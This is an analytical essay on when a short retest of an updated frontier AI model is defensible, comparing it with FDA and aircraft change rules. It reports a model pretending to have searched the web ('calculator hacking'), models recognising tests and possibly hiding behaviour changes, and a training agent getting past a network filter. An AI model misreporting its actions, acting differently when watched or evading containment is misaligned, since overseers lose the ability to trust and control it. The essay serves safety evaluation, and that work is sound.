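A saturated test can miss a change that matters. If the reference model already scores 100% on a hacking benchmark, no update can score higher, even if it is more capable. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to compare models on tests that can still show a difference between them. Safety tests can saturate too. Kaplan had an AI judge rate answers from 1 to 7, and 97% of the answers from his comparison model got a 7. The ratings showed essentially no difference between that model and one trained on 75% harmful advice, partly because the comparison model's ratings were already so close to the maximum. Anthropic's test of influence campaigns probably had the same problem with Claude Fable 5.1.

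A retest can also miss a risk that nobody has written a test for, as happened when OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. More recently, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. At OpenAI, they took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour. They found that this method would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

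But they already knew what had happened when they ran that check, and their forecasts for a later model were less reassuring. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. Simulation also misses very rare events. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

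A third problem arises when testers find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after the last full assessment. AISI's hacking tests gave much higher estimates when models could use more tokens. If a new method raises the scores of the reference model and the update equally, the comparison will show no difference, although both models may now be above a danger threshold. A developer can guard against this by testing both models with the old and new methods, and by checking the scores against the threshold as well as against each other.

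Settings can hide a change in behaviour in the same way. Kaplan's model trained on 75% harmful advice seemed unaffected when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the same model gave the desired answer on self-interest 30 points less often than the comparison model. Asking more questions with reasoning on would only have made the misleading result more precise. Kaplan tested small models that he had deliberately damaged, so the effect may be weaker in frontier models, but developers can easily test both settings.

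Models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment evaluations, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Simulated conversations came much closer to real ones on all of the study's measures.

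A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Kaplan's questions looked very much like tests, but the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the others. He also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as before. But Kaplan couldn't rule out a model hiding a change on purpose. The risk in a retest is greatest when the updated model recognises tests more often than its reference model, as GPT-6.2 Astra apparently did.

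### Which updates and risks a short retest can screen

| What might have changed | What a short retest can do |
|---|---|
| Common behaviour, such as refusals or flattery | Detect a change of a few points with hundreds or a few thousand prompts |
| A dangerous skill far below a threshold | Rule out a large gain, if the benchmark isn't saturated |
| A dangerous skill close to a threshold | Detect a clear gain, but not rule out a smaller one that matters |
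| Harmful answers at rates below about 0.1% | Little, without tens of thousands of prompts or methods built for rare failures |
| A kind of misbehaviour that has no test | Nothing, unless someone also searches realistic conversations for surprises |
| Behaviour that a model hides when it recognises a test | Very little |

Short retests work best for changes in serving software and for compressed models. In these cases the developer expects almost no difference, can run the old and new versions side by side, and knows that any consistent drop in performance is probably a fault. A change to the default reasoning time needs a safety check as well as a quality check. In one of Kaplan's experiments, even the model trained only on correct advice gave the desired answer on self-interest 97% of the time when allowed to reason at length and 84% when not allowed to reason.

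Update B, the rewritten system prompt, is also a good candidate for a short retest because the developer can compare the old and new prompts on the same weights, as long as it tests them in the product people will use. A short retest of Grok's new instructions might well have caught the July 2025 failure if it had included replies to extremist posts.

For Update A (new post-training on the same base model), a short retest can screen common behaviour and skills that are far from a danger threshold. It can't show that the update is safe in an area where the reference model was already close to a danger threshold.

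A short retest is least useful for Update C, which adds tools and a longer running time. The old tasks don't test the new abilities, and past conversations contain few situations where a model could have used them. The developer can add long tasks that require the new tools, but each attempt costs more to run and the results vary more, so the retest soon becomes long.

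## When is a short retest defensible, and what could replace testing at every release?

A short retest is easiest to defend when an update changes little of what the earlier full assessment relied on and the developer can withdraw the update quickly. The case for it is weakest near a danger threshold, where the harm from missing one dangerous update could far outweigh the burden of years of full testing.

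### What a short retest saves

A safety test is worth running only if its result could change a decision. If a developer fixes a bug in how its servers store text, repeating a study of whether the model helps novices make a pathogen would almost certainly produce the same result.

Short retests also give specialists more time to test larger changes. If one expert team covers 13 releases a year and ten need half a week each, the other three get almost 16 weeks each instead of four, enough to design new tests as well as run the old ones. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its three-month deadline, which had favoured frequent tests over better ones.

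Full testing can also delay repairs. If a developer finds a way to extract weapons advice from its model and retrains the model to refuse, four weeks of testing would leave the flaw in the released version for four more weeks. The developer can often reduce the risk in the meantime by adding a filter or returning to an earlier version, although returning doesn't help if the earlier version has the same flaw. One compromise is to ship the repair after a short retest, provided the update contains nothing else, and finish the deeper tests within a fixed number of days.

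*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes a related argument about AI that government agencies use, which is that a full legal process for every minor adjustment would freeze deployment. An agency would instead update its file on the system, give notice and explain the expected effects only when a change significantly affected outcomes, reasoning or the groups of people involved. Even this lighter process needs some testing of every update, since the agency can't otherwise know whether outcomes have changed.

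### The Future Society's three tiers

The Future Society proposes matching the scrutiny to the type of update. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* describes three tiers:

- Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to a new platform would need a comprehensive risk assessment.
- Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would need a simplified assessment or none.
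- Safety improvements would get encouragement, though the essay doesn't specify how much testing they need.

The essay also recommends standard public documentation for every model change, which would expose many silent updates.

A developer can apply these tiers before running any tests, because it knows what it plans to change. But the type of update is only a rough guide to its risk. Under these tiers, an iPhone app for an unchanged model would need a comprehensive assessment. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have counted as a minor improvement, because OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle, yet the essay uses that update to show why oversight is necessary.

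The proposal may also save less work than it seems to. The 143 changelog entries cover five developers over 16 months, or about 21 updates per developer per year. If the 61.1% that could raise systemic risk all went into the top tier, each developer would need about 13 comprehensive assessments a year. At four weeks each, these would occupy one team all year.

The Future Society acknowledges that the hard part is defining and measuring changes so that a large gain in capability doesn't go undetected. A developer could reduce that risk by running an automated screen on every update and adding tests, but never removing them, based on the type of update.

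### When developers judge their own updates

Calling an update minor saves a developer weeks of work, so even an honest developer has a reason to do it. Random audits would weaken that incentive. If an outside evaluator randomly chose one in ten "minor" updates for deep tests costing $1.5 million each, the audits would cost an average of $150,000 per minor update. They would miss most mislabeled updates, but the developer couldn't predict which updates the evaluator would check.

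Developers can also game the labels. A developer could split a large change into several small ones, or add a new capability to a safety repair and call the whole release a safety update. Comparing each release with a fixed reference model addresses the first tactic, because the small gains still add up. For the second, the developer should give a mixed update the testing that its riskiest part needs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* similarly ties its trigger to the substance of a change rather than the existence of an update.

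Another objection is that test results go out of date even without an update, as people find better ways to use a model. Developers could set an expiry date for every full assessment, so that unchanged models are also reassessed. Choosing the date involves guesswork, but outsiders can challenge a poorly chosen date more easily than the lack of one.

New tools can raise risk without changing the weights, so unchanged weights shouldn't be enough to qualify an update for a short retest. The developer should treat tools, running time and access as part of what it tested. It could also give the reference model more tools and time in the full assessment than it will have at launch, so that adding one of those tools later would need much less new testing. The hypothetical Update C would qualify for a short retest only if the developer had prepared for it in this way.

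### An invented break-even

Suppose that full testing costs $1.7 million per update, and that a $0.2 million automated screen would send only 20% of updates on to deep tests costing $1.5 million. Screening first would then cost an average of $0.5 million per update, saving $1.2 million.

Now suppose 1% of updates are dangerous. Full testing would miss some of them, and the screen route misses a further 30%. The extra chance of releasing a dangerous update is therefore 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. The screen pays for itself only if the average harm from each extra missed update is below:

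$1.2 million ÷ (0.01 × 0.30) = $400 million

All these inputs are invented. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the starting case | Saving per update | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2M | $400M |
| 0.1% of updates are dangerous | $1.2M | $4B |
| 5% of updates are dangerous | $1.2M | $80M |
| Screen misses a further 10% | $1.2M | $1.2B |
| Screen misses a further 60% | $1.2M | $200M |
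| Screen sends 50% of updates to deep tests | $0.75M | $250M |
| Deep tests cost $3M | $2.4M | $800M |
| Deep tests also delay sales worth $15M | $13.2M | $4.4B |

The inputs aren't independent. A screen that sends half of all updates to deep tests should miss fewer dangerous ones, which would raise the break-even figure again.

The share of dangerous updates matters most, and it varies with the kind of update and the kind of harm. A short retest is easy to justify for a change that might make a chatbot more flattering for a few days, but much harder to justify when the possible harm is catastrophic. At $100 billion of damage, the starting case breaks even only if fewer than one update in 25,000 is dangerous, and no developer has enough experience to establish a rate that low.

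The calculation is also different for the company. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, it will find the screen worthwhile until total harm reaches $4 billion. The cost of delay widens this gap because the company loses the sales, while other people bear most of the harm.

A developer won't get the missing numbers quickly from experience. If it made 13 updates a year and 1% were dangerous, it would produce a dangerous one about every eight years. It could learn more by running the screen on models it had deliberately damaged, as Kaplan did in his experiments, though accidental faults may be harder to detect.

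### Approving changes in advance: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to allow updates to medical devices without reviewing each one. Manufacturers normally need the agency's authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so retraining an AI model that reads X-rays could require a new application each time. A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency authorise planned changes in advance.

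The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the manufacturer should submit. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, with the same three parts to a plan:

1. A description of the changes. There should be only a few, each specific enough to test.
2. A protocol for making each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will learn of the update.
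3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol and documents what it did. The guidance isn't binding, but the authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from it may face seizure of its products or an injunction.

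One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, a retrained model can go into use if it significantly reduces false alarms and its ability to detect instability stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original version's.

In a second version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan didn't include a way to test it. A frontier developer could adopt the same rule, so that an update that gave a model an unexpected skill would not qualify for a short retest, even if it passed every planned test.

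Other parts of the FDA's approach address problems that short retests share. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which limits gradual decline. It keeps test data away from the model's developers, and the FDA asks how it will limit what they learn about test data it reuses. If a version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. It can test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, but it can't keep rerunning the test until the model passes.

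The method used to make a change matters as well as the outcome. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan lists this change, but it has to use a different standard for the correct answers from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too, whereas AI developers can rewrite their own triggers for retesting.

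Some manufacturers use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for overall accuracy, and the manufacturer checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. But such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%.

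### How aircraft rules treat small changes

American aircraft rules have a stricter default. Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a design change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the applicable requirements. An AI policy with this default would require a full assessment unless the developer could show that an update was minor.

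The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also decides whether a change is "significant", which generally determines whether the affected parts must meet current safety rules or can follow older ones. It considers the change together with all earlier relevant ones, so a manufacturer can't avoid the newer rules by making many small changes. A change is automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The EU's code for AI models has a similar trigger for changes that undermine the developer's case for accepting a risk.

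Long experience hasn't ended disputes over which changes count as major. AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reported that a parts manufacturers' association had objected to draft guidance on minor and major changes. The association thought the draft would add uncertainty and require extra certification for changes that were clearly not major.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

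Most medical devices have a narrow purpose and can be tested against known answers. A manufacturer can collect X-rays, establish which ones show a misplaced feeding tube and count how many its model gets wrong. Nobody can assemble a set of test questions that covers everything people might ask a frontier model to do. Attackers also search for ways to make a frontier model fail, which patients don't do with a medical alarm.

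The FDA's plans must also keep a device within its intended use, and the agency wants changes specific enough to test in advance, but frontier developers often release a model because it can do something new. Update C and any version of Update A that produced unexpected skills would probably fall outside an FDA-style plan. Compressed models, serving changes and limited edits to a system prompt are better candidates for one.

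The largest difference is that the FDA must authorise the plan before the manufacturer can use it. The EU's AI Office can question a developer's framework, but it doesn't approve each model or a schedule of future changes. A plan that the developer wrote and approved itself would lack the medical system's main protection.

The FDA hasn't settled how to test generative AI either. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the agency's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for language models that grade other systems. A 2026 FDA discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on modified generative devices, but it doesn't specify what evidence is needed for a change selected by an AI grader. Automated short retests for frontier models rely heavily on similar graders.

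### Testing by date or by measured capability

Developers could separate deep tests from releases altogether. The table compares six ways to rely less on testing at every release, assuming the developer carries each one out competently.

| Approach | Sudden gain in a dangerous skill | Harmful edit to a system prompt | Danger before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment on a calendar | Found at the next date | Found at the next date, if still in use | Found only if internal models are included |
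| Trigger based on measured capability | Found if a test covers the skill | Usually missed | Found if tests run during training |
| Testing in training and internal use | Found if a test covers the skill | Missed if the public prompt differs | Often found |
| Evaluators inside the company | Found if they can test the model | Found if they see prompt changes | Found if they have access |
| Staged release with rollback | Often missed if misuse is rare | Often found if the results are visible | Missed |
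| Fewer releases, all fully tested | Usually found before launch | Missed unless prompt edits count as releases | Missed |

Scheduled assessments, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, give testers a predictable workload. They can also catch silent updates, because evaluators test whatever is in service on the day. In the invented year of ten updates, quarterly deep tests would bring the total cost to $11 million, compared with $20 million for deep tests on every update. But a dangerous model could be in use for months before the next scheduled test.

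Outside reviewers already look for such schedules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero for evaluation frequency because its framework didn't tie testing to a fixed period or to growth in computing power. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, quotes another developer's goal of evaluating systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. The developer later replaced this goal with an assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards.

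A trigger based on measured capability can work quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, described tests of the unreleased Astra over the previous few days. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI was possibly the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

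But if a trigger imposes heavy requirements, the developer has an incentive not to conclude that a model has reached it. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, crossing a capability threshold could require expensive protections or even a pause. Having an outside evaluator make the measurement could reduce that incentive, though the developer would still decide how to respond to the result.

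### Risk before release: OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's experience in August and September 2026 shows why testing at release can come too late. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the Hugging Face breach OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

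According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development for safety reasons. The company cited the breach and Astra's hacking ability.

The September pause followed further incidents before release. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, a rule requiring tests only before a public launch would not have applied.

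OpenAI's automated monitoring now operates during this earlier period. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The system covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, so it doesn't depend on anyone deciding whether a new checkpoint is a major update.

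Monitoring can only partly replace release tests. The September incident happened after OpenAI had begun using these controls. Customers also use models differently from staff, with other tools and instructions, and some try to get past refusals. Evidence from training could allow shorter tests before release, but it can't show how well the final safeguards will hold up in public use.

### Evaluators inside the company

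Outside evaluators with permanent access could directly address the problem of self-classification. They could see the internal record of changes, choose some for deeper tests and question a decision before the update shipped. Anthropic's agreement with METR could develop in this direction.

Staff numbers are a constraint, since placing two evaluators at each of six companies would take 12 people, about a third of METR's staff in August 2026. Anthropic has argued that broader outside review of its Risk Reports isn't yet feasible, because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to work with them. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also grow reluctant to criticise it, so they would need the right to publish their findings and income the company didn't control.

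### Staged releases and fewer releases

In a staged release, the developer gives an update to a small share of users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and an update causes a serious failure in one of every 100,000. A full release would cause about 1,000 failures on the first day, while a release to 1% of users would cause about ten.

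Those ten failures help only if somebody recognises them. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, so the company expanded the release. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider in advance what would make them return to an earlier version. Such criteria, if written down, might have led OpenAI to withdraw the model sooner, but only if the criteria had included a measure of sycophancy.

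A rollback can restore a chatbot's tone, but it can't recover weapons instructions that a user has already copied or model weights that people have downloaded. Staged release therefore suits failures that are common, visible and reversible. For rare catastrophic misuse, it works better if the first users are trusted partners.

The simplest alternative is to release less often. A developer that combined the ten hypothetical updates into four fully tested releases would spend just under $10 million on testing instead of $20 million. But each release would contain more changes, which would make the cause of a fault harder to identify, and customers would wait longer for fixes. The developer might also make more silent updates between official releases. If it slowed down alone, it could lose customers to faster rivals, so this option depends more than the others on an agreement between companies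 or a rule that applies to all of them.

### If models learn while people use them

These approaches all assume that a model stays the same between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights changed continuously in response to its users. A chatbot can remember a user's name without any change to its weights, by looking up stored text. A developer can delete a harmful document from storage but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

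The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from the suggestions programmers accept. It might become better at exploiting security flaws because security researchers discuss them with it. It might also learn to refuse less often, because most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose and are happier when the model complies. Both changes could happen without an attack or a developer's decision, so there would be no update to classify as major or minor.

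Testing more often is only a partial answer, because the model could learn from the tests. A developer could avoid this by copying the weights every night, switching off learning in the copy and testing that. The developer would also need a fixed reference model to compare the nightly results against, and the deeper tests would still take weeks, during which the live model would change again.

The essay suggests setting limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state and evaluating it again if it exceeds them. It also proposes logging what the model has learned and separating the parts that produce safe behaviour from those that keep learning. Developers could also check whether the internal features responsible for refusals survive each round of learning. Researchers don't yet have mature tools for this, and nobody has established which measure of drift would correspond to danger.

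Regulators of narrower systems have begun to address the problem. The FDA will consider plans that include automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers limit those updates. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act treats changes planned in advance differently for "high-risk" systems that continue to learn, a separate category from general-purpose models. A change to such a system's intended purpose, or an unplanned change that affects its compliance, can require a new assessment.

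The FDA also distinguishes updates that reach every device from those that adapt a device to one hospital or patient. Local updates would be especially expensive to test in frontier models. If 10,000 business customers each had a version that learned from their own staff, screening every version once, at $0.2 million each, would cost $2 billion. The developer would have to test a sample of the versions or restrict what they could learn.

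According to the essay, frontier models are still some way from learning continuously at scale. For now, developers mostly update weights in separate steps, so they have a fixed model to test before each release.
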